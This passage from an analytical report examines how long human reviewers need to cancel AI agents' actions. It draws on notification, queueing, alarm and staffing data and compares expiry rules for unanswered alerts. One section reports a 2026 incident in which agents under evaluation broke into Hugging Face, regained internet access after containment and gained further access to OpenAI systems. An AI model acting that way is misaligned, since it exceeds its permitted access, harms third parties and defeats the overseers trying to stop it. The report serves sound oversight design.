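People see most phone notifications within minutes, but often not within the first minute. *Didn't You See My Message?* (Pielot, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2014) logged how quickly 24 people attended to instant messages on their phones and found a median delay of about 6 minutes. *I'll Be There for You* (Dingler and Pielot, 2015) collected more than 55,000 messages from 42 people over two weeks and estimated that people were attentive to their phones for about 12 hours a day. When attention lapsed, it returned within 5 minutes in 75% of cases.

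*Large-Scale Assessment of Mobile Notifications* (2014), which covered more than 40,000 users, gives a much shorter time, with about half of the clicks on notifications coming within 30 seconds. But this counts only notifications that people clicked, and people who click are more likely to have had the phone in hand already. The shop would likewise underestimate its manager's typical time if it counted only the alerts the manager answered.

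Sound seems to matter less than one might expect. In another study by Pielot and colleagues, people received about 64 notifications a day and usually viewed them within minutes, even with the phone on silent. They probably checked their phones so often that they didn't need the sound. A delay of minutes may be fine for a message from a friend, but it is too long when a person has only one minute to cancel an agent's action.

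Someone at a desk can be much quicker. *The Cost of Email Interruption*, by Jackson, Dawson and Wilson, reports that employees of a British company, observed in the early 2000s, reacted to 70% of new emails within 6 seconds and to 85% within 2 minutes. The mean was 1 minute 44 seconds, at least 17 times the median, because of a few slow reactions. Dealing with an email takes longer than opening it. Kooti and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, found a median reply time of 47 minutes, and about one reply in ten took more than a day.

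The shop's manager has about 33 seconds of the 60-second window to look at the phone and decide, according to the estimates in Section 3. If the acknowledgment time had a median of 6 minutes and a σ of 1, its 95th percentile would be about 31 minutes. The manager may answer the shop's alerts faster than ordinary messages because the alerts are rarer and can have their own sound, but only a trial with the manager would show this.

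### On-call pages, hospital alarms and security alerts

Software companies have engineers on call who must answer a page when a service fails. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, gives typical response targets of 5 minutes for services that customers use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. These targets suggest what a company can reasonably ask of people it pays to be available, though they don't show how often engineers meet them. Even the stricter target is five times as long as the shop's window.

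For *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2017) filmed the care of 100 children and measured how long nurses took to respond to alarms. The median, after statistical adjustment, was about 10 minutes, but it was about 1 minute for alarms that signalled a potentially lethal heart rhythm. Only about 0.5% of alarms required action, so the nurses had good reason not to hurry to every one. Nurses may also have responded slowly in some cases because they sensibly chose to stay with another child.

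The nurses' response times rose by about 15% with each hour of the shift. At that rate, a median of 5 minutes at the start would become about 15 minutes after eight hours. Nobody knows whether the same rate applies to a shop manager, but the possibility is a reason to run trials late in the day as well as in the morning.

For security alerts, most figures come from companies that sell security products. Prophet Security's *State of AI in Security Operations* (2025), a survey of security leaders, gives an average of 56 minutes before anyone acts on an alert and another 70 minutes to investigate it. Respondents said their teams never investigate about 40% of alerts. Prophet sells software that investigates alerts, so it benefits if the current wait looks long. The figures are also respondents' estimates rather than logged times.

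Even an average that a company calculates from logs is a poor basis for choosing a delay, for the reasons in section 2. It also usually leaves out alerts that nobody answered, and it can include alerts that software acknowledged automatically.

### How escalation works

Escalation means sending an unanswered alert to someone else. Suppose the shop has a manager and a deputy, and each answers within 5 minutes 80% of the time.

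1. The system alerts the manager. In 80% of cases, the manager answers within 5 minutes.
2. In the other 20%, the system alerts the deputy when the 5 minutes are up.
3. The deputy answers within the next 5 minutes in 80% of those cases, which adds 16 percentage points.

Together, they answer 96% of alerts within 10 minutes. A third person with the same record would raise this to 99.2% within 15 minutes. The true figures would be slightly higher, because the manager may still answer after the first 5 minutes.

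The 96% figure is right only if the manager and the deputy miss alerts independently. Suppose they are in the same meeting 10% of the time and neither looks at a phone there. Each could still answer 80% of alerts overall, but together they would answer only about 89% within 10 minutes. Adding a third person from the same meeting wouldn't help much. A deputy who works elsewhere is more useful than one who attends the same meetings as the manager.

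The system could instead alert both people at once, which would bring the 96% forward to 5 minutes. But this interrupts two people every time, and each may assume that the other is dealing with the alert. A compromise is to alert the manager first and wait only a minute or two before alerting the deputy. The right wait depends on how quickly managers acknowledge alerts. If almost all the answers that come within 5 minutes come in the first minute, the other four minutes are mostly wasted.

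The cancellation window has to cover every escalation step, plus the time to read, decide and cancel. With two 5-minute steps, it has to be longer than 10 minutes. A 60-second window would close before the deputy was alerted. The deputy may also need longer than the manager to judge the batch, because the deputy didn't request the apology and so can't recall that it was meant for 300 customers. Answering an alert doesn't cancel the action, so the escalation shouldn't stop for good when someone taps "seen" and goes back to the stockroom.

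### What happens when alerts have to queue

If several agents work for the shop, a second alert can arrive while the manager is still judging the first. The simplest model of this is the single-server queue. It assumes that alerts arrive at random, that one person handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long.

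If μ is the number of alerts the person can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive, the mean total time per alert, including both waiting and handling, is

mean total time = 1/(μ − λ)

With an average handling time of 1 minute, μ is 60 alerts an hour. At 30 alerts an hour, the mean total time is 1/30 of an hour, or 2 minutes. At 54 alerts an hour, it is 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes. The total times are also exponential, so the 95th percentile is about three times the mean.

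| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean total time | 95th percentile | Share taking over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 1.1 min | 3.3 min | 1% |
| 12 | 20% | 1.25 min | 3.7 min | 2% |
| 30 | 50% | 2 min | 6 min | 8% |
| 45 | 75% | 4 min | 12 min | 29% |
| 54 | 90% | 10 min | 30 min | 61% |

When alerts rise by 80%, from 30 to 54 an hour, the mean total time increases fivefold. At 54 an hour, the manager has only about 6 minutes per hour to catch up after a busy spell, so a backlog lasts a long time. At 60 or more, the backlog keeps growing, so no window is long enough.

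The mean total time also depends on how much handling times vary. At 54 alerts an hour, it would be 5.5 minutes if every alert took exactly 1 minute, and about 13 minutes if handling times followed a lognormal distribution with the same mean and a σ of 1. One alert that takes 10 minutes to investigate delays every alert behind it, so the shop may gain more by setting such alerts aside than by making the manager read faster.

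If the manager and the deputy both take alerts from the same queue, the mean total time at 54 alerts an hour falls from 10 minutes to about 1.25 minutes. That includes 1 minute of handling, so the average wait before someone starts is only about 15 seconds. These figures assume that both people work on alerts full time, not that the deputy steps in only when the manager doesn't answer.

Real alerts would probably wait longer than those in the model, because they arrive in clusters. A single fault, such as a broken order database, can cause many agents to make mistakes at once. In the model, the manager is also always ready to start on an alert when the queue is empty. If the manager is in the stockroom, the time taken to acknowledge the alert adds to the wait.

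On the other hand, a manager would sensibly skip alerts whose windows have already closed, which keeps the real queue shorter than the model's. But the agent has already carried out those actions without review. A system that reports only how long the manager took to handle alerts would leave out the skipped ones, and could show short times on days when most windows expired.

### How many windows are open at once

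Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects three averages:

number in the system = arrival rate × time in the system

Little's law holds for any stable system, without assuming random arrivals or exponential times. In the queue above, when 30 alerts arrive an hour and each takes an average of 2 minutes, including the wait, an average of one alert is waiting or in progress. When 54 arrive an hour and each takes an average of 10 minutes, the average is nine.

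The same law gives the average number of cancellation windows open at once. If agents open 54 windows an hour and each stays open for 1 minute, the average is 0.9. With 5-minute windows it is 4.5, and with 30-minute windows it is 27. These figures assume that every window runs its full length. Fewer will be open if the manager can release good batches early.

A longer delay can only partly solve the shop's queueing problem, because it gives each alert more time in the queue but doesn't reduce the minutes of reading the manager has to do each hour. At 54 alerts an hour, the delay has to be about 30 minutes for the manager to reach 95% of alerts in time. The manager's screen would then show up to 27 countdowns at once, and finding the most urgent one would take time that the queueing model leaves out.

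The order in which the manager answers alerts also matters when their windows differ in length. If an alert with a 1-minute window arrives behind three with 30-minute windows, a manager who answers in order of arrival will probably not reach it in time. Starting with whichever alert has the least time left would prevent this and barely delay the others.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries had this problem long before AI agents existed. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, according to the official investigation. The alarms came every 2.4 seconds on average, which left no time to read them or work out which ones mattered.

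Two widely used guides limit how often alarms should reach an operator: *EEMUA Publication 191*, from a British association of equipment users, and the American standard *ISA-18.2*. Both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes as acceptable. *ISA-18.2* sets the most an operator can manage at about two every 10 minutes. It defines more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an alarm flood, in which operators are likely to miss some.

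These limits come mostly from industry experience and judgement, not from experiments that measured how performance falls with each extra alarm. They look strict next to the queueing table, where a person with 12 alerts an hour is busy only 20% of the time. The difference is probably due to handling time, since an operator may need several minutes to find the cause of an alarm, correct it and check that the plant has recovered. If that takes 5 minutes on average, 6 alarms an hour fill half the operator's time and 12 fill all of it.

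The shop's alerts take less time each, so the manager could handle more than 12 an hour with no other work to do. For a manager who also serves customers and pays invoices, 6 an hour may already be too many. The standards also require that operators be sent only alarms they need to respond to. Nearly all of the shop's alerts would fail this test, since they are about batches that are fine.

### How many robots one person can supervise

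Robotics researchers have asked how many machines one person can look after, which they call fan-out. They define neglect time (NT) as how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) as how long the person then needs to get it going again. The standard formula is

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

If each agent works for 10 minutes between alerts and needs 1 minute of attention each time, the fan-out is 11, because ten agents can work while the person deals with the other one. This is the maximum, since it requires each agent to need help exactly when the person becomes free.

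When alerts arrive at random times, they queue. Suppose the time an agent works between alerts and the time a person spends on each alert both follow exponential distributions, and each agent stops until it gets an answer. A person with 11 agents is then busy 84% of the time, and the average alert takes about 3.1 minutes from start to finish, instead of 1 minute with no queue. With five agents, it takes about 1.5 minutes. Stopping limits the queue because a waiting agent can't raise another alert. An agent that keeps working during a cancellation window can open more windows, so new alerts don't slow down when the person gets behind.

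In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of simulated drones, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting time to the calculation of how many drones one operator can control. They counted the time a drone waits while the operator works out what it was doing, while other drones are ahead in the queue, and while the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Including these waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Most of the reduction came from operators not noticing that a drone needed help.

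Their result for management by exception, a highly automated version in which the drones carried on unless the operator stepped in, applies closely to cancellation windows. This level of automation should have removed most of the queueing, but unnoticed problems alone still cut predicted capacity by 36%. The comparison is imperfect because the operators watched a display all the time, while the shop manager may have no display in view. That difference suggests the manager would notice less than the operators did.

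### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

By August 2026, agents directed by Anthropic employees worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, according to the company's October 2026 workforce study by Wilmers and colleagues. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* notes that the ratio leaves out fully autonomous agents, so the total is higher. Agents that run at the same time count separately, so three agents that work for one hour add three hours, as 爱范儿's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains. The ratio therefore measures how long agents run rather than how much useful work they do.

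In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. On average, agents waited about 20 minutes for every 5 minutes they worked.

The 80% mixes slow answers with nights, weekends and abandoned sessions, unless the study removed those gaps. Suppose an agent works from 5 to 7 in the evening and then asks a question, which its user answers at 9 the next morning. The session has spent 14 of its 16 hours, or 88%, waiting, although nobody was slow to answer during working hours.

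A rough calculation suggests that such gaps make up a large part of the waiting time. If the six agent hours are all working time, and both figures describe the same sessions, each hour of an employee's work comes with about 24 hours of agents waiting. Few people have 24 unanswered questions at once throughout the day. The 80% figure is good evidence that agents often wait for people, but it can't be used as an acknowledgment time.

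Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also criticizes the study for not discussing whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may do the business very little harm. With cancellation windows, though, the window would have expired on each question that a person left until the morning, and the agent would have acted.

#### Too much to read

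Section 3 mentioned that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Hochstein gives the study's estimates by department, at 250 words per minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
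| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer reading nonstop could read only about 40% of the output. Work enters this queue faster than one person can handle it.

The agents' requests also don't show which are urgent. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. If all alerts look equally urgent, a person can only answer them in order of arrival or guess which matter most. An alert for a cancellation window could at least show how much time is left, how many people the action affects and whether anyone can undo it.

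Some alerts also reach the wrong person. 爱范儿 describes an employee who had moved to another job but kept getting questions from agents about company T-shirts and mugs, because old documents still named them as responsible. A cancellation window could run out before the employee forwarded the alert, so the shop has to keep its contact list current.

Employees have responded by managing their agents more actively. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of interactive sessions spent on work such as monitoring agents or writing instructions for groups of them rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer set up an assistant to sort the requests that other agents sent. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. Meetings probably lengthen acknowledgment times, and they are likely to make several people unavailable at once.

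Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the agents and encourages its staff to use them. Most workplaces will have fewer agents per person.

### The alerts in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident involved no cancellation windows, but people received and examined several alerts before they stopped the agents for good.

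OpenAI published a technical report with the times of its own alerts. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, summarises Hugging Face's account.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Alert or signal | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary |
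| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems sent an alert after an internal service failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service and shut it down that day; the evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 9–13 July | Several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals | Hugging Face did not raise their priority enough to connect them while the attack was under way; its security team cut the agents' access on 13 July |
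| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 |

The 27 June alert came 12 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Staff answered it, investigated and correctly identified the evaluation it came from, but judged that the run could continue. More time to answer wouldn't have changed that decision. In the terms of section 2, staff failed to recognise a bad action rather than responding too late. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

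The response on 5 July was much stronger. Staff shut down the affected service, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But OpenAI's incident response leaders didn't yet understand how much the agents were communicating with each other, and the agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, the day after the evaluations resumed.

#### One action every 22 seconds

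Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 agent actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. On 11 July, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds.

If a system had held each action for 60 seconds and alerted a person, an average of 2.7 actions would have been waiting at once over the whole period, and 5.3 on 11 July (by Little's law). If each alert took a minute to judge, nearly three people would have been fully occupied day and night, and more than five on the busiest day. The average rate of about 163 alerts an hour is more than 13 times the maximum manageable rate for one operator in *ISA-18.2*.

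Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions also led nowhere. A reviewer would have had to find the few harmful steps among thousands of failures. People could have done this only if software had first selected a small number of actions for them. OpenAI's automatic review system was not in use during the evaluations, but OpenAI later ran it on some of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

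#### From the 19 July alert to the link with Hugging Face

The alert on 19 July eventually led OpenAI to connect its agents to the break-in. More than five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the runs, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems in that time. This delay includes the investigation and the decision to stop, so it is a better guide than an acknowledgment time to how long a window the people on duty that day would have needed.

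The alert also came nearly six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an attacker had used them, and OpenAI learned from this reply that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

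Hugging Face, where the attack had spread over a weekend, now pages a responder within minutes for any serious signal, on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI plans to define which agent behaviour staff must escalate and who has the authority to pause or stop the agents. OpenAI's plan addresses the decision on 27 June more directly, since paging people faster helps only if they are willing and allowed to stop the run.

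## When nobody is there as the window opens

The shop has nobody on call. If the manager goes home at 5 p.m. and an alert arrives at 5:10, nobody sees it until 9 the next morning, or until Monday if it arrives on a Friday. An absent manager may take days to respond, while a slow one takes only a few seconds or minutes longer than expected.

### How long an alert waits for someone to return

Suppose one manager works from 9 to 5, Monday to Friday, and can't be reached at other times. Suppose also that the agent is equally likely to act at any moment of the week. The manager is there for 40 of the week's 168 hours and away for the other 128, or 76%, which consist of four 16-hour nights and a 64-hour weekend.

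An alert waits longer than t hours if it arrives more than t hours before the end of its gap. Each night contains 16 − t such hours and the weekend contains 64 − t, so the share of all windows that wait longer than t is

- (4 × (16 − t) + (64 − t))/168 = (128 − 5t)/168, for t up to 16 hours
- (64 − t)/168, for t from 16 to 64 hours

Setting the first expression to 50% gives a median wait of 8.8 hours, and setting the second to 5% gives a 95th percentile of 55.6 hours. Both figures include the 24% of windows that open while the manager is there, when the wait is zero. Among windows that open while the manager is away, the median wait is 12.8 hours, the mean is 20 hours and the 95th percentile is 57.6 hours. No wait exceeds 64 hours.

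The same expressions show how little a moderately longer delay helps.

| Delay | Windows that end before anyone returns |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 76% |
| 1 hour | 73% |
| 8 hours | 52% |
| 16 hours | 29% |
| 24 hours | 24% |
| 48 hours | 10% |
| 64 hours | 0% |

A 24-hour delay includes no working time if the window opens between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Sunday. Those 40 hours are 24% of the week.

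With attendance at 24% instead of 90%, the 60-second window in section 2's example stops only 18% of bad batches, not 69%.

Agents don't act at random times. If the shop's agent runs one job at 2 a.m. every night, every window opens when nobody is there. Each week, five of the seven windows wait 7 hours for someone to arrive, Sunday's waits 31 hours and Saturday's waits 55. Moving the job to 9:30 on weekday mornings would solve this without changing the delay.

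Holidays make the longest waits much longer. A public holiday on a Monday stretches the weekend to 88 hours. In that week, 38% of 24-hour delays end before anyone returns, as do 14% of 64-hour delays. If nobody covers for the manager during a two-week holiday, the gap is 400 hours, or nearly 17 days. Over a full year, 25 days of leave and 8 public holidays raise the share of hours when nobody is there only from 76% to 79%, so a shop's average attendance barely reflects these longer gaps.

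### Longer delays, attended hours and shift cover

The most direct remedy is a delay longer than the manager's longest absence. In an ordinary week, 65 hours gives the manager at least one working hour to cancel any batch. But a batch prepared at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, when the manager is available to check it, would not go out until 3 a.m. on Friday unless the manager released it early. Delays of a day or more exist in finance, but few shops would accept one for routine email. A public holiday that extends the weekend would also make 65 hours too short.

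A better version counts only the hours when the manager is there. With a one-hour window, Tuesday's 10 a.m. batch leaves at 11. A batch from 4:30 p.m. on Friday waits half an hour that day and another half hour on Monday morning, so it leaves at 9:30 on Monday. Windows that open at random times last 17 hours on average instead of 65, and the manager still gets a full hour to cancel each batch.

This clock depends on detecting when the manager is there. If it follows the rota, it will keep running when the manager is ill on Monday. Software can check for activity instead. Chrome for Developers (2020) describes a browser feature that notifies a website when a user has been idle for longer than a threshold the developer sets. If the software waits for 10 idle minutes before it treats the manager as away, a 60-second window can open and close after the manager has left the room. A very short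 threshold would stop the clock while the manager sat reading the alert, which is a much safer mistake.

Counting only attended hours also lets alerts pile up. If the agent opens two windows an hour all weekend, 128 alerts are waiting at 9 a.m. on Monday, each with an hour left. At a minute per alert, the manager can judge at most 60 of them by 10 o'clock, and the other 68 batches go out unread. The shop can prevent this by starting each alert's clock only when the manager opens it.

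Shift cover is the only one of these remedies that brings a person to the alert sooner, but it is expensive. Someone with the leave described above works about 1,820 hours a year, so covering all 8,760 hours takes nearly five full-time employees. The person on the night shift also didn't make the original request, and may see bad batches so rarely that the low-prevalence effect from section 5 becomes severe.

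Partial weekend cover takes much less staff time than full cover. Suppose someone checks the alerts for a few minutes at 9 a.m. on Saturday and again on Sunday. The longest gap falls from 64 hours to about 24, so a 25-hour delay would include at least one check in every ordinary week. Without the weekend checks, the delay would have to be about 40 hours longer to do the same. If the person forgets Sunday's check, the gap grows to two days.

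### Checking for presence before the clock starts

A system can also wait to start the window, or pause its work altogether, until it has some sign that a person is present. OpenAI built a feature like this into an earlier agent that could use websites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the agent entered "Watch Mode" in sensitive contexts, such as when it was logged into an email or bank account, and then paused whenever the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in the Atlas browser also paused on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching.

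Neither design is current. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now says that the agent is no longer available, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. Their successor handles the user's absence differently. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that keeps working after the user closes the computer, but is designed to stop and ask for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment or booking.

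The newer approach suits people who want to leave an agent running. If the user is asleep, a payment waits while harmless research continues. But this approach depends more heavily on the agent recognising which actions need confirmation. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the earlier agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. The figure was 100% for financial transactions and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. Those results may not carry over to the current system, but they suggest that an agent can learn to ask reliably when the categories are clear.

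Phones make some absent people reachable. OpenAI's *Working on your phone* describes how to approve a requested action from a mobile app while the task runs on a computer elsewhere. This would help a manager who is at a supplier's warehouse, but not one who is asleep or on a plane.

A presence check has two weaknesses. The person can leave just after passing it, so it works well for a one-minute window but poorly for an hour-long one. A person can also be active on the computer without looking at the alert. Having the manager open the alert before the clock starts gives stronger evidence of attention than mouse movement does, but a manager who opens it and then turns to a customer will still miss the one-minute window.

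The check doesn't shorten the wait either. An action that the agent prepares on Friday evening still waits until Monday. The check only makes the system hold the action until then, whereas an ordinary window would have run out after a minute.

### What the system does when time runs out

The expiry rule determines what the system does if nobody responds before the window closes. If the rule is to carry out the action, the system treats an empty office as if a manager had read the alert and had no objection. That assumption is wrong for 76% of the shop's windows.

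The table compares four designs for the same manager, who recognises 80% of bad batches and, when present, is in time to cancel 96% of those.

| Design | Bad batches stopped | Effect on harmless batches |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, then carry out | 18% | 1 minute's delay |
| 24 hours, then carry out | 61% | 24 hours' delay |
| Hold until the manager is present, then 60 seconds | 77% | 15 hours' delay on average |
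| 60 seconds, but drop if nobody is present | 94% | 76% never go out |

The third design keeps the 60-second window but changes the rule for when nobody is there, which raises the share of bad batches stopped from 18% to 77%. Lengthening the window to 24 hours instead raises it only to 61% and delays harmless batches more. The expiry rule can therefore matter more than the window's length. The advantage depends on poor attendance, and in a control room with a crew on every shift the two rules would give nearly the same result.

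Dropping the action looks best in the second column because it discards every batch, good or bad. It makes sense for actions that the agent can easily prepare again or that will be useless by morning.

If the system also holds the action when a manager is present but doesn't answer, the window becomes an approval request (see section 1). The third design avoids this by letting the batch go ahead only if someone has opened the alert and hasn't cancelled.

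#### Defaults and guidance from makers and governments

HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* describes these choices in a product for running agents on industrial data. When nobody answers a request for human feedback, the agent can continue with the action, skip it for the current cycle, or reject it. The default is to continue after 5 minutes. By the arithmetic above, nobody would return within 5 minutes in about 76% of cases, so a company that kept this default would have almost no protection outside working hours.

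HiveMQ puts important actions, such as stopping a production line or writing to customers, in a "controlled" category that requires explicit approval. It recommends waiting 10 minutes for that approval and then rejecting the action. Because the general default is to continue if nobody responds, it seems wise to set the rejection explicitly, as HiveMQ recommends.

HiveMQ offers three options for agents that run overnight: sending notifications to someone on call, running the agent only during staffed hours, or setting a short timeout after which the agent continues. It limits the last option to actions that are acceptable to run without approval. This limit matters because a short timeout provides almost no oversight when nobody is there to cancel the action.

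AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends the opposite default. Its *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers to set a time limit and a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation, for when no reviewer responds. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lists approvals without time limits or fallbacks as a common mistake, because agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. The same document sorts actions into those the agent performs alone, those the agent performs while notifying someone, and those that need approval.

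Long holds can also fail for technical reasons. On one AWS service for running agents, a session ends after 15 minutes if it stops answering health checks while it waits for a reviewer, so developers have to run the wait separately. AWS also recommends storing the full context of a decision before notifying the reviewer. A manager who opens Friday's alert on Monday will need that context because they will probably have forgotten the request.

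Government guidance also favours stopping. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that agents stop by default and pass uncertain cases to a human reviewer. It calls for prior human approval of high-impact actions, with system designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions need it. It also recommends quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, so that hold has no time limit.

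Some products have more than one rule. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that OpenAI's earlier agent required the user's oversight for sensitive tasks, but could sometimes proceed automatically if the user gave no feedback. Having different rules can be reasonable if they depend on what the action could do, but a buyer then has to find out which rule applies to which action.

### When holding the action does harm

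Holding a batch is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than the errors it prevents. In section 2's example, 1 batch in 1,000 is bad, and each bad batch costs $10,000. A manager who recognises 80% of the bad batches saves an average of about $8 per batch. An unattended batch waits 20 hours on average, so holding it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than about 40 cents an hour.

The assumed cost of delay in Section 2 is 1 cent per second, or $36 an hour. At that rate, even a 15-minute hold costs more than it saves, so the shop would do better to send unattended batches without holding them. The true cost is probably close to zero for an apology that reaches customers at 9 a.m. instead of 2 a.m., but it could be far more than $36 an hour for a warning to stop using a faulty heater.

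An email can also go out of date while it is held. By Monday, some of the late parcels may have arrived, and an apology written on Friday will confuse the people who have them. The mail tool should therefore check the order list again before it sends a held batch, and drop batches that are too old to be useful.

In HiveMQ's example of a controlled action, an agent finds that a production line has failed its quality checks and asks for permission to stop it. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, the system rejects the request and the line keeps running. If this happens at 5:10 p.m. on a Friday in a plant with no weekend staff, the line could produce faulty goods until Monday, unless another safeguard stops it. A new request from the agent would also go unanswered.

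Here, it is probably safer to let the agent stop the machine than to block it, as with the car in section 4. Whoever sets an expiry rule has to compare the harm from wrongly taking an action with the harm from wrongly blocking it. Sending a mass email by mistake is usually worse than failing to send it, but failing to make an emergency stop, or to lock an account that appears to be stolen, is often worse than doing so unnecessarily.

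An urgent action may also have a milder substitute that is easier to undo. The system can carry out the substitute at once and leave the full action for a person. The agent could send the line's output to a storage area for inspection while it waits for permission to stop the line. The shop's agent could post a short safety notice on the website and hold the detailed email to customers. This works only if someone has thought of the substitute beforehand, and some emergencies don't have one. For those, the plant needs a person on call or automatic protection that doesn't depend on the agent.

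### Oversight before and after the action

If people are so often absent or inattentive when an agent acts, that may be the wrong time for oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a philosophical case for moving much of the oversight away from that time.

Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she gains little from having the agent. If she only checks overall patterns occasionally, she finds problems after they have done harm. The agent might decline a series of meetings for reasons that would each look sensible to her, but over a week turn away a disproportionate number of students who need supervision.

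The argument builds on Thomas Sheridan's account, in which a supervisor of automation plans the work, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. Monitoring becomes harder as the machine does more, and people's attention drifts. Baum and colleagues conclude that effective supervision has to shift towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. Before the agent starts, the group's head writes down the agent's purpose, what it may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Later she reads the record of its actions and revises these instructions.

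This argument is persuasive for agents that take many small steps. It fits the evidence in section 5 that people are bad at watching for rare errors. Written limits also apply at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. A limit of 500 recipients would have caught the shop's batch of 5,000 with nobody present.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that the approach also takes regular time and attention from the person in charge, and that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control if people treat them as a formality. Some harm also can't be undone by learning from it, such as 5,000 emails that the agent sent before anyone read the log on Monday.

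Repair also seems to get little attention from the people who build agents. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources on agents. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but points at which someone could step in were clear in only 6, and ways to recover from a wrong action in only 2. The sources were not a representative sample, and a system may have controls that its makers don't describe. Still, these findings are a reason to check that a wrong action can be repaired before relying on review afterward. Shi and DiFranzo also point out that a checkpoint comes too late if the payment or message has already gone out.

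A long window with a hold rule can avoid part of this problem, because the agent's work doesn't affect anyone until some time after it is finished. Suppose the research agent prepares its refusals during the day and the system holds them until 5 p.m. The head of the group doesn't have to be there while the agent works. She can look through the list before 5 p.m., notice that most of the refusals are to students, and cancel those before any student receives one. She wouldn't get this overview from approving each refusal individually.

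This mostly adds to Baum and colleagues' position. They still allow for intervention, and their written instructions include the conditions under which the agent must call a person back. "Hold every refusal to a student until I have seen it" could be one of those conditions. They argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including the ability to interrupt them. Holding selected actions would help preserve that ability while nobody is watching.

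Reviewing held actions has limits too. At 24 messages an hour, an eight-hour day produces 192, which would take more than three hours to read at a minute each. The head of the group can therefore hold only some of them, and has to choose which in advance. A pattern that emerges over a month may not be visible in one day's list. Held actions can also block later ones. If the agent has to wait until 5 p.m. to decline a student's request for a 3 p.m. slot, it can't safely offer that slot to a journalist before then.

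## Delay lengths in use and how often people cancel within them

Cancellation windows in use range from five seconds for an email to a week or more in some blockchain systems. Designers rarely explain how they chose the length and almost never publish how often people cancel. The shortest windows depend on the person who just acted to notice the mistake, so they are a poor model for the shop manager.

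### Undo send in email

In 2009, Gmail began offering a five-second window for cancelling a sent email. In *New in Labs*, Gmail designer Leggett (2009) distinguished regret that comes the morning after from regret that comes immediately, as when someone forgets an attachment. A window of a few seconds helps only with immediate regret.

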